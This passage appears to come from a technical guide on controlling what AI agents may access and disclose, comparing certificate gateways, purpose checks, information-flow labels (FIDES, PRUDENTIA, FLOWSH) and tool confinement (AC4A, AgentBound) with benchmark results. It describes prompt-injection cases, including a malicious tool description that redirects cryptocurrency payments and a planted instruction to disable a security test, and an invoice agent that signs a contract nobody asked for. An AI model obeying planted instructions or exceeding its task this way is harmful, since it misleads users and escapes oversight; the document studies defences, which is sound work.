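Zhu and Wang first ran 176 synthetic tasks using certificates they had written themselves. For attacks and ambiguous requests, they set an exposure indicator to 1 if an unjustified high-risk tool remained visible or the gateway accepted an action outside the request. The indicator was 1 without certificates and 0 with them. This shows that the gateway can apply a correct certificate, but not that the certificates prevented harm, because the system carried out no unsafe actions with or without them.

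In a harder test, language models wrote the certificates and planned the work. Three models each attempted 34 tasks three times, for a total of 306 trials, 198 of which involved an attack or an ambiguous request. The system carried out none of the unsafe actions, but it accepted 40 as drafts for someone to review. The rate of acceptance ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 depending on the model.

In 24 of the 40 cases, the agent increased an amount and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description led the agent to propose what looked like an ordinary new record. Drafts have no effect until someone approves them, but they take up reviewers' time, and a busy reviewer may approve a bad one.

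The system was also poor at completing legitimate work. In 108 legitimate trials, the agent never finished a task without review. It produced a usable draft in 36 trials, and in 67 it failed because it made an invalid call. Zhu and Wang then recalculated the results with stricter checks on the certificates' limits:

| Checks | Unsafe drafts accepted (of 198 trials) | Legitimate drafts produced (of 108 trials) |
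|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 36 |
| Stricter limits | 15 | 15 |
| Stricter limits, also applied in a standard format at the gateway | 0 | 15 |

Removing all the unsafe drafts would therefore have removed 21 of the 36 legitimate ones. That result may be optimistic, because Zhu and Wang designed the stricter checks after seeing which cases had failed.

The main difficulty was writing precise certificates. In a separate test, the models identified the right kind of action 73–85% of the time, but the right limits on data only 18–58%. All three were open-weight models well behind the best models of late 2026, so a current model might write better certificates. The 306 trials also included no runs without certificates for comparison. The underlying system already saved risky changes as drafts, so it may have stopped many unsafe actions by itself.

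### What an agent may keep

An agent may need to read information that it has no reason to keep. *Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether they have a meeting reminder. To answer, an agent may read a notification that includes the sender, time, place and a phone number. The user needs only a "yes" or "no", but the agent might save the other details in its memory or pass them to another agent.

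Purpose IR turns the user's request into a small program that specifies what the agent may read as evidence, what it may work out from that evidence, and which results it may keep or use in an action. A language model suggests the program's contents, and ordinary software checks them and builds the program. This model receives only the user's request, so an instruction hidden in a notification can't expand what the agent may keep. If the request calls for one meeting link and the evidence contains two different ones, the system keeps neither.

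Chen and colleagues prove two properties, assuming that the program runs correctly. One is that every fact the agent keeps must come from an output that the program allows. The other concerns differences in the evidence that shouldn't matter. Let O₁ and O₂ be two sets of evidence that give the same answers wherever the program reads something it needs for its outputs. If K(O) is the factual content that the agent keeps, then

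K(O₁) = K(O₂).

Suppose the firm's pricing tool returned both a price and a margin, and the program read and kept only the price. Two results with the same price but different margins would leave identical notes, so a salesperson who later questioned the agent couldn't learn the margin from them.

In tests on 1,200 cases across three systems for building agents, Purpose IR kept unauthorised information out of what the agent retained in 99.6% of cases. In 83.3% of cases, it met this privacy requirement and also retained the information the task needed. The closest alternative, an information-flow system called Fides, was almost as private but met both requirements in only 55.8% of cases.

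Results were weaker on 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark that tests an agent's actions instead of its stored information. With Purpose IR, the agent's action was both private and helpful in 77.3% of cases, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method. The action failed the privacy test in 13.4% of cases, so limiting what an agent stores doesn't fully control what it discloses.

Purpose IR can combine several pieces of information, but the main test didn't require this. Chen and colleagues report that a simple list of permitted fields would have scored the same. On another 300 requests that tested combinations, the system produced the right program for 194 with a small language model and 288 with a larger one. The guarantees apply to the program rather than to what the user meant, so a misread request can still lead the agent to keep the wrong information.

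### How intent-based and task-based control differ

Zhu and Wang's system uses intent-based control, which limits an agent to what its user asked for. Task-based control limits the agent to what the task needs, as MiniScope tries to do and as Cisco recommended for its laptop order. In the older model, the permitted purposes are attached to the data and don't change with what the current user wants.

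These approaches can lead to different access decisions. Suppose the bid agent's ordinary permissions allow all the actions below, and contracts may be used to prepare bids.

| Action | Purpose-based | Intent-based | Task-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana asks for training slides showing margins, and the agent opens the price model | Refuse, because the firm prohibits using the model for training | Allow, because Ana asked for it | Allow, because the slides need it |
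| Ana asks for a bid using only this customer's contracts, and the agent opens another customer's | Allow, because it is for a bid | Refuse, because Ana excluded it | Refuse, unless the bid can't be prepared without it |
| Ana asks for a draft proposal, and the agent sends it to the customer | Allow, because it is for a bid | Refuse, because Ana asked only for a draft | Refuse, because a draft doesn't need sending |

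Intent-based control is useful against prompt injection because a planted instruction doesn't come from the user. It offers little protection when the user asks for something improper. Purpose-based control can block such a request if the system knows the real purpose, but a purpose like "prepare bid" covers many actions that Ana may not want. A firm could require each action to match both the user's intent and the permitted purpose.

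Zhu and Wang also warn that a certificate supports a decision about one action and doesn't prove that later uses of the data will be proper. Byun and Li likewise left information flow out of their model. If the agent copies a figure from the price model into a proposal, the prohibition on training doesn't automatically apply to the copied figure.

### Purpose limitation under the GDPR

EU law also restricts the purposes for which organisations may use personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect such data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids them from then processing it in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The EU's earlier rules, which Tschantz and colleagues quoted in 2012, had almost the same wording.

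The price model may contain no personal data, in which case the GDPR wouldn't apply to it. But the customer records name individual buyers and might include notes on how they negotiate. If the firm collected those notes to manage its customers' accounts, it would have to decide whether using them to train sales staff is compatible with that purpose. Neither Ana's request nor the agent's permission to open the records would settle the question.

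The legal test is more flexible than Byun and Li's. Under Article 6(4), an organisation has to consider factors such as the connection between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, and the possible consequences for the people concerned. A new purpose may also be lawful because those people consented to it, and Article 5(1)(b) allows certain research, archiving and statistical uses. The firm can't get this judgement from a purpose tree, but once it has decided, an administrator can add "train sales staff" to the allowed or prohibited purposes for the notes, and the database can apply the decision to every query.

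The GDPR also requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. *Share No More Than the Request Requires* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) outlines a system that would apply this principle to each query from an outside agent. What it shares would depend on the requester's relationship to the person as well as the stated purpose. For example, a cardiologist checking for drug interactions wouldn't receive notes from the patient's psychiatric sessions.

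Article 5(2) requires the firm to be able to show that it complies. Access logs alone aren't enough, because the same actions may fit both a permitted purpose and a prohibited one. The firm also needs a written statement of the agent's purpose and a record of how the firm decided which uses were compatible with that purpose.

Purpose limitation still applies after the agent has read the data. If the agent stores a note about a buyer while preparing a bid and uses it a month later to coach a new salesperson, a purpose check on the customer records won't detect the new use.

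## Restrictions that follow data through copies, summaries and agent memory

An ordinary file can cause the same leak as shared memory. If the bid agent summarises the price model for the finance analyst and saves the summary in a folder that the sales team shares, Ana can read the margins because the summary takes its permissions from the folder rather than the price model.

One remedy is to label the price model and copy the label to everything derived from the model, so that the summary is as restricted as its source. This depends on lineage, the record of which sources a piece of data came from.

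### Markings and read filters

In Foundry, a data platform from the software company Palantir, some access controls follow data and others don't. Palantir's *Access control propagation* explains the difference.

A marking is a label on a dataset, file or column. Users can open a resource only if they hold every marking on it, and a dataset built from marked data inherits the markings. According to Palantir's *Security Overview*, Foundry uses its lineage records to pass them on. A row or column filter compares the user's attributes with a policy and returns only the rows or fields that the user may see. Nothing attached to the results lets later software apply the policy again.

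Palantir lists operations after which a filter no longer applies, including copying rows into another table, downloading a file and a tool call by a language model. The tool call returns only what the current user may see, but the model can then summarise that data and pass it on "with no remaining association to the source policy". Delegated access therefore limits what an agent can read for its user, but not where the text goes next. Palantir recommends markings if the protection has to cover derived data or model outputs, and both markings and filters if different users should also see different rows.

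Markings are harder to remove than ordinary permissions. Palantir's *Markings* explains that even a dataset's owner can't remove one without a separate, centrally managed permission. In one example, each money-laundering investigation has its own marking, and only that case's investigators hold it. A report that drew on two cases would inherit both markings, so only someone assigned to both cases could read it.

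Foundry also uses lineage to control what leaves the platform. Palantir's *Interact with external systems* describes workspaces where people write code that uses company data. Each connection to an outside system can have a list of the data markings allowed for export. A connection to Hospital A might allow Hospital A's patient data but not Hospital B's. If someone loads Hospital B's data into a workspace that has this connection, Foundry blocks access to that data.

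The check covers the whole workspace instead of each transfer. A similar rule for the bid agent would stop any session from using both the price model and a connection to a customer's purchasing site. This would block some harmless work, but nobody would have to work out what the agent had done with the margins.

Labels can follow data only along paths that the system records. Cloudera's *Propagating classifications through lineage* describes how labels on table columns pass to other tables when lineage has captured the transformation. If an employee retypes labeled figures into a spreadsheet, the system has no record of the transfer, so the label doesn't carry over.

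### How labels combine

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, summarise the theory behind such labels, citing a 1976 paper by Dorothy Denning. Labels form a partially ordered set, where ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive as ℓ₁. The order is only partial because some labels, such as "sales only" and "finance only", aren't comparable. Any two labels have a join, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the least restrictive label that still includes the restrictions of both. If data z comes from x and y, its label is

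ℓ<sub>z</sub> = ℓ<sub>x</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>y</sub>.

A label can simply be the set of people who may read something. A smaller set is more restrictive, so the join of two labels is the intersection of their sets. For drafts by the bid agent, this gives:

| Draft uses | Permitted readers of each source | Permitted readers of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and customer records | {sales, finance} and {sales} | {sales} |
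| Contracts and price model | {sales, finance} and {finance} | {finance} |
| Customer records and price model | {sales} and {finance} | nobody |

A priced proposal falls in the last row. Neither Ana, who asked for the draft, nor the customer can read it until someone with authority over the sources releases it. Releasing data, which researchers call declassification, means deliberately giving it a less restrictive label.

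The firm could make part of this decision in advance. The pricing tool described earlier returns a price without the margins behind it. If finance agrees that sales may read these prices, the tool can label them {sales, finance}. A draft that combines them with customer records is then labeled {sales}, so Ana can review it. Sending the draft to the customer requires another release, which her approval could provide.

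Combined labels help protect some conclusions drawn from permitted data, because a conclusion inherits the restrictions on all its sources. But if an agent infers the secret deal from the banker's and the lawyers' calendars, anyone allowed to read both calendars could still read the agent's note about the deal, since neither calendar's label covers it.

Labels can also record whether data is trustworthy. The simplest scheme has two values, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted source is untrusted. An agent can use these labels to limit the effects of prompt injection.

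### FIDES: labels inside an agent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the system that Chen and colleagues compared with Purpose IR. FIDES tracks both who may read data and how trustworthy the data is.

1. **Labelling.** Tools label the data they return, either as a whole or field by field. An email's permitted readers might be its sender and recipients, while its text is untrusted.
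2. **Propagation.** The agent's context has the combined label of everything in it, and the model's output takes that label too.
3. **Checking.** Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy.
4. **Hiding.** If a tool's result has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.

The policy has two main rules. An action with significant consequences, such as a bank transfer, is allowed only if the decision to take it and its arguments come from trusted data. An action that sends data to a set of recipients R is allowed only if all of them are among the data's permitted readers S, or

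R ⊆ S.

A firm can apply either rule or both, depending on the tool. It can also relax the rule about arguments, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for an email but allowing untrusted text in the body.

Without hiding, one untrusted document would make the whole context untrusted and block most later actions. Suppose Ana asks the agent to summarise a customer's tender and send the summary to her manager. FIDES puts the tender in a variable. The planning model passes the variable to a quarantined model, a separate language model with no tools, which writes the summary. FIDES stores the summary in a second variable, which the planning model sends to the manager without reading the contents. An instruction planted in the tender might spoil the summary, but it can't change the recipient or trigger another tool call.

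The planning model sometimes needs a fact from the hidden text, such as whether an email requests a meeting, before it can create a calendar event. The quarantined model can answer "yes" or "no", and FIDES can show the planning model that answer without showing it the email. Costa and colleagues add the type of answer to the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source but reject free text. A yes-or-no answer can hardly carry a planted instruction, although a false "yes" can still cause harm, as in Zhou and Zhang's example. The planning model can also open a variable in full, but the model's context then takes on the variable's label.

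#### What the guarantee covers

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let d₁ and d₂ be two versions of the firm's data that differ only in secret information, and let g be the effect of a particular sequence of steps by the agent. If =<sub>L</sub> means "has the same public part", then

d₁ =<sub>L</sub> d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) =<sub>L</sub> g(d₂).

The guarantee is that if the agent takes the same steps, the public data will be the same, whatever the secrets are. It doesn't cover what someone can learn from the agent's choice of steps. If the bid agent offers a discount only when the margin is above 20%, a customer who gets an offer learns something about the margin, even if the message doesn't mention it. Preventing this would mean blocking almost every publicly visible action after the agent has read a secret, which Costa and colleagues consider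 too restrictive.

#### Results on AgentDojo

The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent and SEAgent. These are the percentages of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
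| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Label checks reduced the share of tasks agents completed, and hiding data recovered only part of the loss. On average, FIDES's completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with checks, but about 34 points lower than that of the agent without them. Some failures were intended. Many banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Other failures happened because GPT-4o confused variables or called tools it didn't need. With o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%, so the loss might be smaller with a current model.

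Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary agent without checks, 21 on FIDES with its checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks with the checks on, but the researchers discounted them after inspecting the results. Their reasons for discounting attacks included that a policy had blocked the action, that a policy had allowed it, or that the attack had changed only some text. A firm might still care if an attacker could change the text of its proposals.

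The test also had unusually good labels. The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a real firm wouldn't know in advance where an attacker would plant text. They hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The results are therefore better evidence that FIDES can stop prompt injection than that it can keep margins from the wrong readers while still doing useful work.

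### Planning around the labels

An agent without access to the policy may break it unnecessarily, for example by opening a variable it could have passed on unread. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that gives the planning model its context's label and the rules for each tool. The model must give a reason for opening a variable and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

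Kolluri and colleagues also argue that earlier tests made label checks look worse than they are. Companies often require human approval for consequential actions, but the tests compared protected agents that got no approvals with unprotected agents that didn't need any. Their alternative measure is the share of n tasks that an agent completes with at most k human interventions:

TCR@k = (1/n) · |{i : task i is completed and v<sub>i</sub> ≤ k}|,

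where v<sub>i</sub> is the number of interventions that task i required. These are the AgentDojo results with o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no interventions (TCR@0) | Total interventions on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | about 17 |

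With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 interventions and FIDES needed 36.8, although PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks when interventions were unlimited (73.2% versus 75.7%). PRUDENTIA did best on WASP, a web-browsing benchmark, where no attacks succeeded and it needed no interventions. But those tasks involved only upvoting or commenting on a post, so the agent never had to read untrusted text.

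PRUDENTIA needs fewer user approvals partly because it asks users to endorse data instead of approving individual actions. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once and the agent can carry out all ten. But if the user misses a planted instruction in an email and endorses it, the agent will trust that instruction too. The experiments assumed that users would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones.

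For confidential data, Kolluri and colleagues have users approve individual actions rather than offering a similar shortcut, because whether private information can acceptably be shared often depends on the situation. With the bid agent, Ana might approve sending one proposal to one customer without making its prices available for other uses.

### FLOWSH: labels stored with files

Agents often use a shell, a program that runs typed commands on a computer. FIDES can check a call such as "send email" before it runs because the effect is clear. A shell command may start other programs, and the files they will read or change are hard to predict. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks each command as it runs.

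FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records the files it opens and the servers it contacts. If F is the set of files and E the set of servers, the command's label is

ℓ<sub>command</sub> = ℓ<sub>context</sub> ⊔ ℓ<sub>arguments</sub> ⊔ ⨆<sub>f ∈ F</sub> ℓ(f) ⊔ ⨆<sub>e ∈ E</sub> ℓ(e).

FLOWSH holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then applies them if the policy allows them or a person approves them. Network requests cannot be undone, so FLOWSH checks each one before it leaves.

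It also stores labels with the files. If the bid agent saves a summary of the margins, a later session that opens the summary inherits its restrictions, even if the agent has no memory of writing it.

Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks of their own and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 shell tasks. They compared it with a sandbox that allowed every action but asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that the action was safe, and with an agent that tracked labels only in its context.

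| Method | Office and research tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sandbox with approvals | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Labels in the context only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

FLOWSH greatly reduced the number of approvals, but somewhat fewer tasks were completed. The test used an ideal approver who rejected every action influenced by an attack and approved everything else. In practice, users approve about 93% of permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent and pay less attention as the requests accumulate, according to an Anthropic report cited by Kim and colleagues. Fewer requests might help, but the researchers haven't tested whether people make better decisions with FLOWSH.

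With no approver, all 51 attacks succeeded in the open sandbox, and none of 40 succeeded against FLOWSH. The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model's output once the model saw the planted text, so this result doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack.

However, FLOWSH completed only 58.8% of the office and research tasks without approvals. It completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. It completed only 6 of the 27 runs that involved both untrusted and confidential data, compared with 21 when the ideal approver was available. Most of the bid agent's work would fall into this last group, because it reads customers' tenders and confidential prices.

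The policy in these tests also let an agent send confidential data anywhere if everything it had read was trusted. The policy prevents attackers from causing a leak, but it doesn't stop the agent from emailing the margins to a customer by mistake. A firm can require that every recipient have permission to read the data, but Kim and colleagues say this may mean more approvals and fewer completed tasks. Completed tasks also took 17–34% longer and used 17–55% more tokens with FLOWSH than in the open sandbox.

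### Search indexes and embeddings

Agents often find information through a search index. To build the index, software splits each document into passages and turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When the agent asks a question, the index returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The original document's permissions don't automatically carry over to its passages and embeddings.

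DataRobot's *Introducing ACL Hydration*, a product announcement, claims that most systems that retrieve passages for a language model keep no record of who could open the original documents. A junior analyst's question might therefore return passages from the board's financial papers. DataRobot's product copies each document's access list into a store separate from the index. When an agent searches on a user's behalf, the product checks the user against these lists and removes any passages the user may not see before they reach the language model. Because the lists are separate, DataRobot can update permissions without rebuilding the index.

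DataRobot's product refreshes its copied permission lists on a schedule, within minutes, so like any stored attribute they can be out of date until the next refresh. The company's claims that this approach eliminates the risk of unauthorised exposure and that agents never use outdated permissions are therefore too strong.

The product is also a read filter, so it doesn't control what the agent does with a passage after retrieving it. But an access list is already a set of permitted readers, so a system like FIDES could use the list as the passage's label and combine it with the labels of everything else in the context.

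### Memory and logs

Agents' memories create a similar problem. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of agent security, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, that agents often store memories as embeddings too. Purpose IR limits what an agent keeps, while labels let it keep more but restrict who can benefit from that information. If the note about a customer's 12% margin had the label {finance}, the agent could use it when working for the analyst but not for Ana.

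A note's label can become outdated when permissions change. Suppose a note draws on two bid files that Ana and her colleague Ben can both read, and Ana then loses access to one of them. If the note has its own copy of the reader list, she can still read it until something updates the copy. If the system instead stores a list of the note's sources, it can work out the current readers at each request:

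readers(note) = ⋂<sub>x ∈ sources(note)</sub> readers(x).

This removes Ana's access immediately, but it can go wrong when a source changes. Suppose finance deletes the margins from the price model and then opens it to sales. An old note may still contain the margins, but the formula would now let sales read it. The system therefore needs the permissions for the version the agent read. Foundry tracks markings in similar detail. Palantir's *Manage markings* explains that a dataset that grows by adding new rows to old ones still depends on the old source data.

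Deleting a source can also remove protection. *Classification Propagation*, the documentation for an early version of the open-source data catalogue Apache Atlas, gives an example in which one table of employee data passes a "personal information" label to another. Deleting the first table removes the label from the second unless another path connects the second table to the label's origin. The second table may still contain personal information. An agent's notes would be safer if they kept their last known label when a source disappears.

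Logs also need labels, because a record of an agent's tool calls may include the data it sent or received. If the bid agent's log contains margins, every IT employee who can read the log can see them. But if the log inherits all the labels from a session that used both customer records and the price model, nobody may be able to read it. The firm could put the time, tool and resource of each call in a general log and store the data separately under its own labels.

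### When labels become too restrictive

As an agent reads more, the label on its context can only become more restrictive, unless someone releases data. Once the bid agent has read customer records and the price model directly, no one is permitted to read anything it then writes in that session, even a message about a meeting time that neither source affected.

A language model's output doesn't reliably show which sources influenced it, so Costa and colleagues give each response the combined label of everything the model received. This is safe but often more restrictive than necessary. They also describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again using only those messages. The new response is of comparable quality and can have a less restrictive label because the model didn't receive the other material.

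Ordinary data processing can have the same problem. Palantir's *Remove Markings from outputs* warns that when a developer groups several jobs in Foundry, every output in the group inherits the markings from every input. FLOWSH treats opening a file as reading all of it. If a command writes a public report and then opens a confidential file, the report also gets the confidential file's label.

A firm can limit this by giving the agent a new context for each task, keeping unrelated jobs apart and using tools that return only the necessary data. Otherwise, employees may be unable to share ordinary work and may press for broad exceptions.

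### Releasing restricted data

In Palantir's Foundry, developers release marked data by changing the code that produces it. *Remove inherited Markings and Organizations* explains that the developer specifies which input's marking should no longer carry over, and someone with permission to remove that marking must approve the change. Any reviewer can block it. *Markings on Iceberg tables* advises using this process only when the firm intends to expose the marked data. Palantir provides a separate way to clear markings from old versions of a table that no longer apply to its current contents.

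The reviewer approves the code, but the data passing through it can change later. Suppose finance approves a program that removes the "margin" column from the price model and releases the rest to sales. Six months later, someone adds a "cost" column. The program still works as approved, but salespeople can now subtract cost from price to find the margin. The program would be safer if it released only a fixed list of columns.

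Removing sensitive fields may also leave some risk. In Palantir's healthcare example, patient data without names gets a less restrictive marking rather than no marking, because someone might identify patients by combining it with other files. Similarly, the firm could release a proposal to one customer without making it public.

Small releases can add up. If the bid agent may tell Ana only whether a margin is above a figure she chooses, each answer reveals at most one bit, but n answers can distinguish 2<sup>n</sup> possibilities. There are 1,001 possible margins from 0% to 100% in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, so Ana could find the exact margin with ten questions. The firm therefore has to limit the total number of answers as well as what each one reveals, and the total has to include answers that Ana gets in other sessions or through other agents.

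## Writing down, enforcing and reviewing an agent's permissions

Roles, attributes, purposes and labels stop different kinds of request, so a firm can require every request to pass all four checks. For a request q,

allow(q) ⇔ role(q) ∧ attributes(q) ∧ purpose(q) ∧ labels(q).

Suppose the bid agent makes these requests for Ana while it works on bid 212, which is due on Friday.

| Request | Role | Attributes | Purpose | Labels | Decision |
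|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a price for the bid on Thursday | yes | yes | yes | yes | allow |
| Approve a discount on the bid on Thursday | no | yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| Look up a price the next Monday | yes | no | yes | yes | refuse |
| Look up a price on Thursday for training slides | yes | yes | no | yes | refuse |
| Email the customer a proposal that quotes another customer's contract | yes | yes | yes | no | refuse |

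A mistake in one check does no harm if another check refuses the request, but checks that use the same information can fail together. For example, if the firm's job system gives the agent the wrong bid number, the attribute and purpose checks will both use it and may both wrongly allow the request.

Combining checks also blocks more legitimate work. If each of four checks wrongly refuses 3% of legitimate requests, and the errors are independent, about 89% of those requests (0.97<sup>4</sup>) will pass all four. A task that needs ten requests would then get through without a wrong refusal only about 30% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Either way, a firm should fix unreliable checks before it adds more.

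### The bid agent's permission record

A permission record states what an agent is for, who is responsible for it and what it may do. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, a named owner and a written purpose. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends an inventory that also lists the systems, data and actions each agent can reach.

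This is a record for the bid agent after the firm replaced the agent's access to the price model with access to the pricing tool. The last column shows what enforces each line.

| Line | Entry | Enforced by |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prepare proposals for open bids | The job system sets the purpose and the data systems check it, but nothing checks that every step serves the bid |
| Owner | Head of sales operations | The agent register, which suspends the agent if the owner leaves |
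| Identity | Its own account, acting for a named salesperson | The login system |
| Resources and operations | Read this customer's record and contracts; request prices; create and edit drafts; send approved proposals | Enforcement points at each system |
| Forbidden actions | Open the price model, source code or design files; approve discounts; delete or export records | Fixed rules at the same enforcement points |
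| Forbidden disclosure | Don't hint at what other customers pay | **Nothing**, if the agent rewords the information and the labels don't follow it |
| Approvals | Someone on the bid team approves the final version | The sending tool, which accepts only the approved version |
| Recipients | The customer's registered contact | The mail gateway |
| Expiry | Access tokens last 15 minutes; the whole grant ends on 31 March 2027 | The server that issues tokens |
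| Review date | 15 January 2027, or earlier if the agent gets a new tool | **Nothing** |

The firm can enforce the last line by having the token server stop issuing tokens if nobody has recorded a review by 15 January. The ban on disclosure is harder to enforce, because a hint may contain no text that a filter would recognise. The person approving the proposal could look for hints but might miss them.

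OpenAI suggests deciding where approval is necessary by finding the agent's "maximum completed effect", meaning the most consequential thing it can do before someone or something else must make a separate decision. With the approval line in force, the worst the bid agent can do is save a bad draft, rather than send a customer an offer that the firm might have to honour.

### Why a prompt isn't an enforcement point

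As with roles, putting the record in the agent's instructions may help it plan but doesn't enforce anything. An enforcement point has to be able to block a call regardless of the model's output.

In its guide, OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that is fixing a bug when it finds text telling it to install unapproved software and disable a security test. OpenAI writes, "Instructions alone are a weak defense". It recommends rules in the code repository that block unsafe changes, and permissions that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the change can't reach the live product.

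An agent can also exceed its task without being attacked. In another of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The supplier and the amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. A payment limit wouldn't prevent this, so new commitments need separate approval.

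A second model can review the agent's calls and flag unclear cases. OpenAI treats these reviews as advisory and warns against relying on them alone to prevent actions that must never happen automatically.

The model must also be unable to change what the check allows. When AC4A, a system that compares the permissions a call needs with those the user has granted, refuses a call, it can have the agent ask the user for permission, look for a workaround, or suggest a permission for the user to approve. In a fourth mode, called "YOLO", a language model works out the missing permission and grants it automatically, so the model can change what the check allows even though the check still runs outside it. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log of what happened.

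### Where to place the check

A firm can check an agent's actions at several points, and each gives it different information.

| Place | What the check can see | Example for the bid agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool, its arguments, the user and the task | Refuse an email to an unregistered address | What the tool's code does once it starts |
| Application | The actual record and its current state | Refuse a contract that belongs to another customer | What happens to the data after it leaves |
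| Network | Where a connection goes | Block connections to unknown servers | Misuse of a permitted server |
| Operating system | Files, running programs and stored settings | Stop a connector from reading saved passwords | What an action means inside a business application |

OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system should enforce payment limits. Microsoft recommends that every system handling a request check it again, because otherwise the agent can get in through any system that relies on an earlier check.

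#### AC4A: permissions for particular records

AC4A works with APIs and web pages. For an API, the application supplies a function that turns each call into a list of required permissions. For a web page, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers any part the agent isn't permitted to use.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. With permission to read the calendar for June 2026, the agent could read June but not July, and it couldn't add an event on 29 June. It could book a flight only after the user granted permission for that specific flight, and it still couldn't read the credit card details. The same permissions worked for both an agent that used programming interfaces and one that used a browser.

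The researchers triggered the forbidden requests to show AC4A blocking them. They didn't measure how often it stops attacks or interrupts ordinary tasks, so the demonstration shows only that such detailed permissions are workable.

The AC4A paper describes the upkeep of the mappings as the system's most significant practical limitation. Instead of starting with no access by default, the agent can see and use any web page element that the configuration file doesn't mention. This is convenient for headings and logos, but if a redesign changes the element that contains the calendar, AC4A may stop hiding the calendar.

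Permissions in AC4A also last until someone removes them. If a user lets an agent change one event, the agent could later use the same permission to delete another event on that date. The firm would need separate software to enforce the expiry line in its record.

#### AgentBound: confined tool servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. It often runs on the user's own computer with all the user's permissions, so a malicious server advertised as a weather forecast tool might also read the user's passwords.

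*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that confines these servers. Each server has a manifest, a file that lists the general abilities it needs, such as reading files or using the network. When the server starts, the user approves particular folders and web addresses. The system then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment that blocks access to everything else.

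A language model can write the manifest from the server's code. The researchers generated manifests for 296 popular servers and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Most didn't reply. Developers reached a verdict on 21 manifests and accepted 17, hence the reported accuracy of 80.9%. The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. These agreed with the generated ones on 96.5% of individual entries, but that figure includes all the abilities that both versions correctly left out. The whole manifest matched for 28 of the servers.

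Most of the differences were abilities the model had omitted. An omission may stop a server from working, but that is safer than giving it too much access.

Bühler and colleagues also tested 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from public collections. AgentBound stopped the attacks involving eight of them and some of those involving a ninth. For example, it blocked a fake Google Maps server from sending data to an unapproved address. It couldn't stop attacks that stayed within the server's permissions. One server, meant to tell the time, had instructions in its description for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with a different tool. The payment tool then worked as usual, but with the attacker's address.

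AgentBound added less than a millisecond to each operation and up to about 400 milliseconds when a server started, so speed is no reason to avoid it. But it wouldn't enforce most of the bid agent's record. For example, a contracts connector needs access to the contract system, and AgentBound can't detect which customer's contract the connector requests. The firm could use AgentBound to confine the connector and something like AC4A to limit which contracts it can access.

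### The life of a credential

**Identity.** The bid agent needs an account that no employee or other agent uses. Microsoft warns that when agents share a password or key, the firm can't tell which of them acted, and revoking access becomes slow and incomplete. It recommends giving an agent a stable identity with time-limited permissions, rather than a new identity for every task.

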